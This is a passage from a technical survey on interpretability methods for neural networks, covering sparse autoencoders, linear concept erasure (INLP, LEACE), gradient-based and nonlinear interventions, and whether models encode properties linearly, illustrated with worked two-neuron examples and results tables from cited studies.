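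The function σ makes the encoder nonlinear, but each latent has a fixed direction dᵢ in the decoder. Changing a latent from fᵢ to fᵢ′ adds (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ to the activation, so only the size of the edit depends on the input, and it does so nonlinearly. Davies and Khakzar therefore place sparse autoencoders between the linear and nonlinear levels. A single latent is linear in what an edit to it can change. The full set of latents contains more directions than the activation has dimensions, so it is not a rotation and the directions can't all be perpendicular. As a result, changing one latent can alter what the encoder would compute for others.

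In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' hope that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true features. They examined whether the latents are complete and indivisible. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model. Adding certain latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved the smaller one's reconstructions, so it had missed some information.

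Larger autoencoders also contained latents that combine simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, and it decomposed a latent for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Such combinations arise because training penalises active latents. For example, six latents can describe every combination of three colours and three shapes with two active at a time, but nine latents, one per combination, need only one active at a time.

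The experimenter chooses the number of latents, and that choice partly determines which properties they can edit separately. For example, suppressing the "Einstein" latent also moves the activation along the "scientist" direction. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several numbers of latents and using the one that works best for the task.

### When a removed property comes back

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They first edited the final layer without masking the words, so BERT's accuracy started at about 94%. Removing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions (264) lowered it only to 90%. Removing information about where phrases begin did not lower accuracy, even though a probe could predict this property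 with 85% accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

The random comparison is less helpful when INLP removes nearly all dimensions. For the grammatical relations between words, INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions and accuracy fell to 7%, compared with 12% after random removal.

Elazar and colleagues then removed part-of-speech information from earlier layers and trained new linear probes on the layers after the edit. When they edited any of the first seven layers, the probes' accuracy fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points. When they edited layers in the second half of the network, it fell by 17 to 46 points. BERT's later layers had made the information linearly available again, especially when many layers remained after the edit.

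Davies and Khakzar take this as possible evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. They argue that INLP removes all linear information, so later layers could not have recovered parts of speech if BERT had encoded them only linearly. But there are at least three other explanations.

The removal may have been incomplete. Elazar and colleagues stopped INLP once the last classifier was within one percentage point of guessing the most common label, and a later layer could amplify a weak remaining signal. They also didn't edit BERT's special tokens, which mark the start and end of a text, so attention blocks could have copied information from those positions.

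The third explanation is that BERT recomputed the property from other information. An activation for the word "cat" can lose its linear part-of-speech information and still identify the word, and "cat" is nearly always a noun. The results with masked words fit this explanation. BERT can't see a masked word, and when Elazar and colleagues edited layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common label. Recovery from some higher layers was better, however, so word identity can't explain everything.

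An activation that identifies "cat" does contain the information "noun" in nonlinear form, but that doesn't show that BERT used this encoding before the edit. The edit can even create the nonlinear encoding, as LEACE did in the two-neuron layer. In the GloVe experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the direction from "she" to "he", so the property was linear by definition. A nonlinear network could still recover it with 85% accuracy after INLP.

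Recovery of a property after linear removal at one layer is weak evidence that the network originally encoded it nonlinearly, but strong evidence that the removal left it available to the rest of the network. The network may therefore still use the property even if the output stays the same after such an edit.

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) found that removing information a linear probe can detect may barely change a model's accuracy. They used sentence pairs whose correct label depends on exactly two features, and edited the activation just before the final classifier of a RoBERTa model, a close relative of BERT. Removing either feature, or both, changed the model's 80% accuracy by less than half a point. Removing information about the label itself lowered a probe's accuracy on the label from 78% to 41%, but the model's accuracy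 fell by only 1.6 points. Rozanova and colleagues think INLP removed too few dimensions to matter. RoBERTa's final classifier also contains a nonlinear layer, so it could have used information that the linear probes missed. Removing the label information did affect a second model, whose accuracy fell by 16.5 points.

An experimenter can respond to recovery by erasing the property at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The experimenter fits LEACE at the first layer, runs the edited activations through the next layer, fits LEACE again there, and continues to the last layer. INLP can't do this because its damage builds up until the output is gibberish.

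When *LEACE* removed linear information about parts of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on linearly encoded information about parts of speech, or on other linear information that correlates with it. SAL, an older method that also makes the property undetectable to linear classifiers, raised the error to 3.24, which is worse than predicting from word frequencies alone. Since both methods removed all the linear information about parts of speech, SAL's extra error most likely comes from damage to other properties. An experimenter who used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

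### Directions that predict well and intervene badly

Even when a network encodes a property linearly, a linear probe may find the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) compares three ways to find the direction. Ordinary least squares picks the direction that best predicts the property. Ridge regression does the same but penalises large weights, with the strength of the penalty set by a constant λ. Distributed alignment search instead picks the direction that gives the best intervention results.

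They explain the difference between the two regressions by looking at the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. On each component, with n examples, the probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n).

Ordinary least squares has λ = 0, so a component along which the activations barely vary can get a large weight from a tiny covariance, even one that arose by chance. Suppose a component that the network doesn't use has covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001, while one that it does use has covariance 1 and variance 5. Ordinary least squares gives them weights of 10 and 0.2, so the unused component dominates the probe. If λ/n is 1, the weights become about 0.001 and 0.17.

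Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer and on Llama-2-7B. The small transformer predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states, so the correct response to any edit can be calculated exactly. For Llama, the property was a person's year of birth. Each prompt was a name followed by "was born in 19", and the model had to supply the decade digit. The edit replaced the activation's component along the chosen direction in one person's run with the component from another's. If the run for someone born in the 1920s receives the component from someone born in the 1980s, the predicted digit should move from 2 towards 8.

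| Model | Method | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance along direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
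| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both models, least squares predicted the property best but gave the worst interventions. On Llama, its mean squared intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. This corresponds to being off by about 3.7 decades, compared with 2.7 for ridge and 2.5 for alignment search, so even the best direction gave only partial control.

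The usual check for a bad probe is to test it on held-out data, but this works only some of the time. On Llama, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on training data to 0.38 on held-out data, so an experimenter would have noticed the problem. On the small transformer, the least-squares probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the ridge probe, but editing along the least-squares direction still had no effect.

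Emneby and colleagues also tested whether many components that have no effect individually might have one in combination. They ran alignment search over the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights in Llama, and it found no effective direction. Ridge regression also does not simply favour directions with high variance, since its direction in Llama put little weight on the top principal component, which had a variance of about 25,600.

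Ridge's success depends partly on how Emneby and colleagues chose λ. They tried a range of values and kept the one with the lowest intervention error, so the method made some use of intervention results. But each candidate direction came from prediction alone, and one still lay within 30 degrees of the direction found by alignment search. They did not measure how the edits affected other properties, so these results don't show whether the edits were selective. The theory covers regression on continuous quantities, and they leave classifiers, which most probing studies use, to future work.

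An earlier study had shown that a linear direction can change Llama's answers about birth years, but an edit along the most predictive direction, found by least squares, had no effect. An experimenter choosing a level who saw only the second result could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that Llama doesn't use the property or that it encodes it nonlinearly.

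## The case for nonlinear interventions

Every layer except the last feeds into further nonlinear blocks, and those blocks can use encodings that no linear classifier can read.

In the two-neuron layer where matching signs mean a singular subject, for example, the next MLP block could compute

|h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂|,

which is 2 for the singular activations, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −2 for the plural ones, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the block needs only four neurons to do this. A network with such a block would gain nothing by making number linearly separable first.

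Davies and Khakzar report another argument for nonlinear probes, that a probe should have a similar architecture to the network it studies so that it picks up information in the forms the network can use. The usual objection is that a flexible probe may learn the task by itself. As an extreme case, they mention captioning systems that attach a language model to a frozen image encoder. We could call the language model a probe of the encoder, but the encoder never learned to write captions.

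Causal probing partly answers this objection because its evidence that the network uses a property comes from the effects of edits, not from the probe's accuracy. If an edit based on the probe changes the output in the predicted way, the probe has probably found something the network uses. The experimenter still needs a way to turn a nonlinear probe into an edit.

### Following a probe's gradient

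INLP and AlterRep need a linear classifier, and kernel methods need a pre-image. Gradient-based interventions need neither, because they search among activations directly.

*What if This Modified That?* (2021) introduced an early version, which starts from the model's own activation and uses gradient descent to change a probe's output. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, based theirs on adversarial attacks, which look for a small change to an input that makes a classifier change its answer. The experimenter trains a probe g and obtains an activation h as in the BERT experiment on the subject's number, except that g can have several layers. To change the encoded value to plural, the experimenter then does the following:

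1. Compute the gradient of the probe's loss L(g(h), plural) with respect to h. The loss is low when the probe gives "plural" a high probability, and the probe's weights stay fixed.
2. Move h a short distance against the gradient. If it leaves a ball of radius ε around the original activation, move it back to the nearest point in the ball.
3. Repeat both steps until the probe returns "plural".

This version is called projected gradient descent. Davies and colleagues also used a faster attack that takes only one step.

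For the same-sign encoding, suppose the probe gives "singular" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−h₁h₂)). The gradient of the loss for "plural" is then proportional to (h₂, h₁). At the activation (3, 1) this is (1, 3), so the search mostly lowers h₂. After two steps of length 1, the activation is about (2.66, −0.95), and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 93%. But from (1, 1) the search gets stuck, because every step changes both neurons by the same amount and they never have opposite signs. A small random shift at the start fixes this.

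With a linear probe, the gradient always lies along the probe's weight vector, so the same procedure becomes a linear edit. Davies and colleagues suggest attacking a linear probe and several nonlinear ones for the same property and checking whether the edits have similar effects. A much larger effect from the nonlinear probes would suggest that the network uses information the linear probe misses. It could also mean that the nonlinear edits did more damage, which Davies and Khakzar warn is a risk with more powerful interventions.

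The method guarantees little about side effects. Suppose the sign of h₂ also encodes the number of "keys". A selective edit to (3, 1) would make h₁ negative and leave h₂ alone. The search instead makes h₂ negative, because that requires moving the activation a distance of only 1, compared with 3 for h₁. Restricting the search to a small ball limits how far the activation moves, but it doesn't prevent this side effect. If ε is between 1 and 3, every plural activation in the ball has a negative h₂, so any successful edit also reverses the encoding of "keys".

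The edit may also fail to change the target property. There is a proof of what LEACE removes, but a gradient-based intervention shows only that one probe's output has changed. *What if This Modified That?* aimed to find activations that change both the probe's output and the model's. If only the probe's output changes, the probe may have been computing the grammatical analysis itself instead of decoding the model's.

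Davies and colleagues applied their method to BERT and RoBERTa on 14 tasks, each of which depends on one relation between words. For example, completing "A laser is a [MASK] which creates coherent light" with "device" requires the relation between a thing and its category. During each task, they edited the model's encoding of each of the 14 relations in turn. They count a model as competent if its answers depend on the relation the task requires and not on the other 13. But an edit aimed at one of the other 13 could also damage the encoding of the required relation and so change the answer, making a competent model look incompetent. The design needs validation probes to rule this out.

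### Storing a sequence by magnitude

The strongest evidence that a trained network can use a nonlinear encoding comes from small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep all their memory of it in a single vector, the hidden state. Each network read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. The smallest network, with 48 neurons, repeated 95% of test sequences perfectly, and networks with 128 neurons or more repeated nearly all of them.

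Csordás and colleagues first expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace. They tested this with a version of distributed alignment search that also learns which rotated coordinates belong to which position. If so, copying one position's subspace from a run on another sequence should replace only the symbol at that position. The intervention worked in large networks but not in small ones. They then tried a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, which worked in medium-sized networks but still not in the smallest.

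Gates control how much of each new symbol a GRU writes into its state. In the large network, individual gates closed sharply at different positions, which left each symbol in its own coordinates. In the small network, all the gates closed gradually and together. This suggested a different hypothesis, that the small network writes a given symbol in the same direction wherever it occurs, but with a smaller magnitude at each later position.

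Csordás and colleagues describe the small GRUs as storing symbols much as a decimal number stores its digits. The number 3.72 stores 3, 7 and 2 on a single line, each at a tenth of the scale of the one before. To read them, we take the largest part, subtract it, and continue with the remainder. In their account, the symbol with the largest magnitude determines the GRU's first output. The network then receives that output as its next input and removes the symbol from its state, so that the second symbol becomes the largest. They call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

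No direction isolates the second digit of 3.72, since there is only one direction. Copying it from 5.18 would replace all three digits. To change the 7 to a 4, we have to subtract 0.7 and add 0.4. The edit that Csordás and colleagues designed for the GRUs does the same with vectors:

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_new − e_old), where sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b.

Here e_old and e_new are learned vectors for the old and new symbols, sⱼ is the scale for position j, and ⊙ is coordinate-wise multiplication. The parameters g, γ, β and b are also learned. The edit adds a vector, but the experimenter has to know the old symbol to choose that vector. A subspace swap doesn't require this knowledge because it overwrites the old value, whatever it was.

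The table shows how often each edit produced the intended sequence, averaged over five training runs.

| Neurons in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The success of the magnitude edit doesn't by itself show that an encoding is nonlinear, because the edit also worked in the large networks, where linear swaps succeed. Csordás and colleagues think it worked there because the large networks also close their gates in order, a pattern the learned scales can reproduce. The case for a nonlinear encoding in the two smallest networks therefore depends on the fact that linear edits failed in them.

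A weak search doesn't seem to explain that failure, because alignment search succeeded on equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs. With 64 neurons, the magnitude edit has 2,176 parameters and the linear search has about 2,700, so the magnitude edit didn't do better by having more parameters. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, so that the scale could no longer shrink exponentially, the magnitude edit's accuracy fell to 21%.

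An ordinary nonlinear probe would not have found this encoding either. On the networks with 64 neurons, both linear and multilayer probes failed to predict the whole sequence at once, but a probe that Csordás and colleagues built to remove one symbol at a time was 98% accurate. A gradient-based intervention that used the standard multilayer probe would therefore have relied on a probe that couldn't decode the sequence. To intervene at the nonlinear level, the experimenter has to guess which of many kinds of nonlinear encoding the network uses.

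A network with 64 neurons can't give each of the 270 combinations of 30 symbols and nine positions its own perpendicular direction. If it encodes position by magnitude, it only has to distinguish 30 directions. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, but they think language models could face the same pressure, because these models also represent more features than they have dimensions. However, an onion representation is only suited to reading a sequence in order or in reverse, and a language model often has to retrieve one particular item from the middle of a text.

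### Curves inside linear subspaces

Researchers also call a representation nonlinear when the values of a property lie on a curve, as the days of the week lie on a circle. This is a weaker claim than the one about the small GRUs, because a linear edit to the circle's plane can still change the day. In the small GRUs, no linear subspace isolates a single position, and swapping the whole state replaces every symbol.

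A curved representation causes problems for experimenters who edit by adding a fixed vector. Suppose the seven days lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Thursday is then at (−0.90, 0.43), and the vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding this vector to Saturday, at (−0.22, −0.97), gives (−2.12, −0.54) rather than Tuesday, the day three days later. This point is more than twice as far from the centre as any day and closest in direction to Friday. Moving only part of the way also causes trouble, because the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is 0.22 from the centre and so doesn't clearly encode any day. Overwriting both coordinates with those of the target day avoids both problems.

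Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They reduced the layer-28 activations to 64 dimensions, averaged them over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output distributions. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path from one answer's average to another's, following either a straight line or the activation curve.

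On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the model's probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. The table gives the accumulated distance between the model's outputs along each path and the curve of its normal outputs, so lower is better.

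| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The comparison somewhat favours the curved path, because it passes through the average activations for the days in between. Those are averages of activations the model produced on ordinary questions, so we would expect roughly ordinary outputs there. Wurgaft and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They chose a path of normal output distributions and searched for activations that would produce them, without using the curve fitted to the activations. The resulting paths followed that curve more closely than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

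This is good evidence that the curve matters for gradual edits. But both paths begin and end at the same two activations, so the curve has no advantage when an experimenter only wants to replace Monday with Thursday. The fitted curve also lies within a 64-dimensional linear subspace. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that experimenters should look for the right geometry instead of the right direction. They seem to be right about steering a model to intermediate values, but their results don't show that swapping a linear subspace fails.

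An edit that moves activations in a straight line can also change a property it was meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution, including its mean and standard deviation. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve.

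They then tried to raise the predicted mean from 300 to 500 by moving the activations halfway along the straight line between the average activations for 300 and 700. The mean reached 500, but the predictions also became much more spread out. When they followed the curve instead, the standard deviation stayed close to 100. In causal probing terms, the straight edit was complete enough but not selective.

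Linear probes would not have revealed this problem. Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish nine values of the mean, and its accuracy was between 87% and 99%, compared with 11% for guessing. Yet steering along the difference between the probe's weight vectors for 700 and 300 also moved the predictions away from the intended distribution. The probe for each value is linear, but the relevant direction changes along the curve. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 performed worse the further it was moved from those values. Gradually changing the steering direction worked better, though only for means between about 300 and 500.

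### The same board with different labels

Whether an encoding looks nonlinear also depends on how the experimenter defines the property. One example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues labelled each square by the colour of the disc on it, found that nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, and concluded that the representation was nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues later found that the representation was linear if they labelled the discs "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move.

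A linear probe for a disc's colour can fail even when the network encodes whose disc it is along a single direction. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Their product m = cp is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose the network encodes m along one direction and p along another. The colour is c = mp, so a probe for colour has to determine whether m and p have the same sign. This is the XOR problem, which no linear classifier can solve. A probe for m needs only one direction, and so does an edit to m. Reversing m without changing p also reverses the disc's colour.

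A defender of linear methods can therefore reply that a nonlinear probe's success may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong variable. The GRU experiments partly support this. In the network with 256 neurons, linear swaps worked 18% of the time when Csordás and colleagues treated single symbols as the variables, and 97% when they used pairs. If they had stopped after the first test, they could have mistaken a linear encoding of pairs for a nonlinear encoding of symbols.

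But changing the variables to pairs didn't help with the smallest GRUs. Also, one can always define some property that a network encodes linearly, such as "whatever h₁ measures", but it may be of no use to the experimenter. "Mine" and "theirs" are convincing labels because the legal moves in Othello depend on whose disc is where. A linear account of the smallest GRUs would need variables that make similar sense for repeating a sequence.

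### Evidence from pretrained language models

In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that no pretrained large language model was known to encode a causal variable nonlinearly. A causal variable, in their sense, is a step in an algorithm that the network implements, and an experimenter can change that step to get the effect that the algorithm predicts. They knew about the small GRUs and Othello-GPT, which are not pretrained large language models, and about the circular representation of the days of the week, which they counted as a linear feature with more than one dimension.

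Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give us a way to test this for circular concepts. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, they used distributed alignment search on Llama 3.1 8B as it answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. To test a subspace for the starting month, for example, they ran the model on "six months after October" and on "two months after April", and copied the activations in that subspace from the first run into the second. If the subspace contains only the starting month, the answer should change from June to December, which is two months after October.

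Linear swaps are enough for months, weekdays and hours. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, they had the predicted effect more than 95% of the time, both for the starting value and for the number of steps to add. The subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours, out of 4,096 in the full activation. After that block, accuracy for swaps of the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer became almost perfectly accurate, which suggests that layer 18 combines the two inputs.

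Feucht and colleagues also found that the model gets its answers without moving around the circle of months. To find the month six months after August, it seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. At the last word of the question, where the model combines the inputs, their probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the relevant subspaces from the sum "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, such swaps produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. An experimenter who saw the circle in the representation of "August" and designed an edit to rotate it at the last word in layer 18 would be editing a structure that isn't there.

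The model does represent the sum with circles, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 12. Each circle lies in a plane, whose coordinates for a sum n and a period T are proportional to sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T). Feucht and colleagues found the planes with linear probes trained only on ordinary addition. They could change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours by overwriting both coordinates in each plane. This is further evidence that linear edits can handle curved representations. However, the edits required circles ten times their normal size, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that these features alone may not be enough to override the model's later computation.

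Neither this study nor the work on curved steering gives a counterexample to the August 2025 statement. The closest candidate is the representation of normal distributions in *The Shape of Beliefs*. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the mean and the standard deviation make separate contributions in independent subspaces U and V. If so, the average activation for a mean μ and standard deviation σ should be

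c(μ, σ) ≈ c(μ₀, σ₀) + u(μ) + v(σ),

where u(μ) lies in U, v(σ) lies in V, and μ₀ and σ₀ are reference values. They measured how the activation changed with each parameter while the other stayed fixed, then added the two changes together. The results didn't match the activations that the model actually produced when both parameters changed. The two properties therefore interact, and perhaps no linear subspace isolates the mean from the standard deviation.

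But this test compared activations without swapping any subspaces. The activation could contain one subspace that depends only on the mean and another part that depends on both parameters. If the model used only the first subspace to set its predicted mean, a linear swap would still work even though addition would fail. An experimenter could check this by running alignment search on pairs of number lists that differ in both parameters and seeing whether swapping some subspace changes the predicted mean without changing the spread.

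If edits to any linear subspace failed to change the network's behavior as predicted, the experimenter would still need two further results to show that the encoding is nonlinear. One is a control, like the one Csordás and colleagues used, showing that the search can find such subspaces where they exist. The other is a nonlinear edit that succeeds where the linear ones fail. Csordás and colleagues point out that most causal work on neural networks has tested only linear interventions, which can't find an encoding like the one in their small GRUs. The scarcity of known nonlinear encodings is therefore weaker evidence for linear encoding than it would be if many researchers had run these tests.

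## Whether an intervention built at one level works at another

The edits available at the three levels are nested. Every edit to a neuron is also a linear edit, because a rotation can leave the axes unchanged, and every linear edit is also a nonlinear edit with a trivial feature map. A linear method can therefore handle a property encoded in one neuron. But a method can fail when the encoding requires edits that the method doesn't allow. We show this with two constructed examples rather than a trained network. Each has two neurons and four equally common activations, so we can work out every edit by hand.

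### Two constructed examples

In constructed example A, a property Z is encoded linearly. Z is 1 at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 0 at (−2, 0) and (0, −2), so it depends on the sign of h₁ + h₂. A second property is the sign of h₁ − h₂. The table compares a linear edit, which projects out the direction (1, 1), with a neuron edit, which zeroes h₁.

| Activation | Z | Second property | After projecting out (1, 1) | After zeroing h₁ |
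|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | + | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 2) | 1 | − | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (−2, 0) | 0 | − | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, −2) | 0 | + | (1, −1) | (0, −2) |

After the projection, (1, −1) could have come from (2, 0), where Z is 1, or from (0, −2), where Z is 0. The same is true of (−1, 1), so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can recover Z. The edit is therefore complete, and it is also selective because it leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ unchanged.

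Zeroing h₁ neither fully removes Z nor preserves the second property. In two of the four cases, Z can still be read from h₂. In the other two, the activation becomes (0, 0), so the second property is lost along with Z. Zeroing h₂ has the same problems with the two pairs of cases swapped, and zeroing both neurons removes all the information.

In constructed example B, the same-sign encoding from earlier, Z is the sign of h₁h₂ at the four points (±1, ±1). The average activation is (0, 0) for both values of Z. LEACE erases a property by making these averages equal, so here it leaves every activation unchanged. This counts as perfect linear erasure, but the product h₁h₂ still determines Z.

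Applying linear erasure to nonlinear features can produce feature values that no activation has. With the features (h₁, h₂, h₁h₂), the averages for the two values of Z are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), so linear erasure sets the third feature to 0. This changes the features of the activation (1, 1) from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0). No activation has these features, because h₁h₂ must be 1 when h₁ and h₂ are both 1.

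The best we can do is find the activation whose features are closest to the target. By symmetry it has the form (t, t), and the squared distance from its features to the target is 2(t − 1)² + t⁴. This is smallest when t³ + t = 1, so t is about 0.68. The table shows the result for all four activations.

| Activation | Z | Features after erasure | Nearest activation | Its product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
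| (1, 1) | + | (1, 1, 0) | (0.68, 0.68) | 0.47 |
| (−1, −1) | + | (−1, −1, 0) | (−0.68, −0.68) | 0.47 |
| (1, −1) | − | (1, −1, 0) | (0.68, −0.68) | −0.47 |
| (−1, 1) | − | (−1, 1, 0) | (−0.68, 0.68) | −0.47 |

The product still has the right sign in every row, so mapping back has undone the erasure. Repeating the whole procedure moves (0.68, 0.68) to about (0.53, 0.53). More rounds would keep shrinking the activation without changing the product's sign.

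Flipping Z fails in a different way. For (1, 1) the target is now (1, 1, −1), and the nearest activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each at a squared distance of 2. Both have the product 0, so neither encodes the opposite value of Z. The activations that do, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are at a squared distance of 4, the same as the unedited activation, so a search for the nearest pre-image would never choose them.

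Example B does have complete edits. Zeroing h₂ leaves only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each comes equally often from both values of Z. This neuron-level edit therefore removes a property that linear erasure didn't touch, but it also removes whatever the sign of h₂ encoded. Any edit that removes Z must fail to preserve the sign of h₁ or the sign of h₂, because the two signs together determine Z. An experimenter has to choose which sign to give up, and the labels for Z give no basis for choosing.

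### Linear erasure in a kernel space

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this remedy on real word vectors in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. They used kernel features Φ(x) instead of activations in RLACE's game between a classifier θ and a projection P.

Suppose the projection removes a single direction w. The classifier's output for an activation z is then

⟨θ, Φ(z)⟩ − ⟨θ, w⟩⟨w, Φ(z)⟩ / ⟨w, w⟩.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that they need to consider only w and θ that are weighted sums of the training examples' features. If w = Σₙ αₙΦ(xₙ), then ⟨w, Φ(z)⟩ = Σₙ αₙκ(xₙ, z), where κ is the kernel. The other inner products also reduce to sums of kernel values.

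This version is too slow to use. Computing the objective once for N training examples takes on the order of N⁴ operations, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the 7,350 words in Ravfogel and colleagues' training set. They therefore used the Nyström approximation, which compares each activation with a limited number of reference points, here 1,024. It converts these comparisons into a vector of 1,024 numbers, chosen so that the inner product of two such vectors approximates the kernel. The game then becomes ordinary RLACE in 1,024 dimensions, and they removed one dimension.

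The result is still a list of features, not an activation. To get back, they trained a network f with two hidden layers to minimise

‖PΦ̃(x) − Φ̃(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)Φ̃(f(x))‖²,

where Φ̃ stands for the approximate features. The first term rewards an output whose features match the erased ones. The second adds a penalty for any feature content left along the removed direction. In example B, the extra penalty would move the answer for (1, 1) from (0.68, 0.68) to about (0.59, 0.59). The product would still be positive, at 0.35.

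### The gender test

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe vectors for 15,000 male-biased and female-biased words. They erased gender with one kernel, mapped the vectors back, and trained new classifiers, called adversaries, to recover it. Before the erasure, adversaries with every kernel, including the linear one, were more than 99% accurate. Gender is therefore linearly separable in the original vectors, unlike Z in example B.

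The experiments used five basic kernels. The linear kernel is the inner product x·y, and the polynomial kernel is (γx·y + α)ᵈ. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels decrease with the distance between x and y, and the sigmoid kernel is tanh(γx·y + α). The experimenter chooses the constants γ, α and d. In the first column of results, the adversary has the same kernel and settings as the erasure. In the other columns, it has the kernel named at the top with fixed settings, except in the last, where it is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Guessing would score about 0.5.

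| Kernel used to erase | Same kernel and settings | Linear | Sigmoid | Polynomial | Gaussian | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Polynomial | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Laplace | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Sigmoid | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

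After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender, a small network could still recover it with 97% accuracy, whichever kernel they had used for the erasure. An adversary with a polynomial kernel reached 98%, even when the erasure had used a polynomial kernel with different settings. Erasing with either of two kernel mixtures worked no better.

They had hoped to find one kernel whose feature space holds all the information about gender, but concluded that the results are evidence against such a kernel. The first row of the table shows that erasure with the linear kernel hardly hid gender from the nonlinear adversaries, and the other kernels did about the same.

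The sigmoid adversary was in effect a second linear adversary, so the partial transfer to it is less impressive than it looks. Ravfogel and colleagues scaled the word vectors to length 1 before the erasure, and this adversary had γ = 0.01 and α = 0. Its kernel is therefore tanh(0.01x·y) with x·y between about −1 and 1, where the function is almost exactly a straight line. It was probably weaker than the first linear adversary, because scaling a kernel down by a factor of 100 makes the effect of regularisation stronger.

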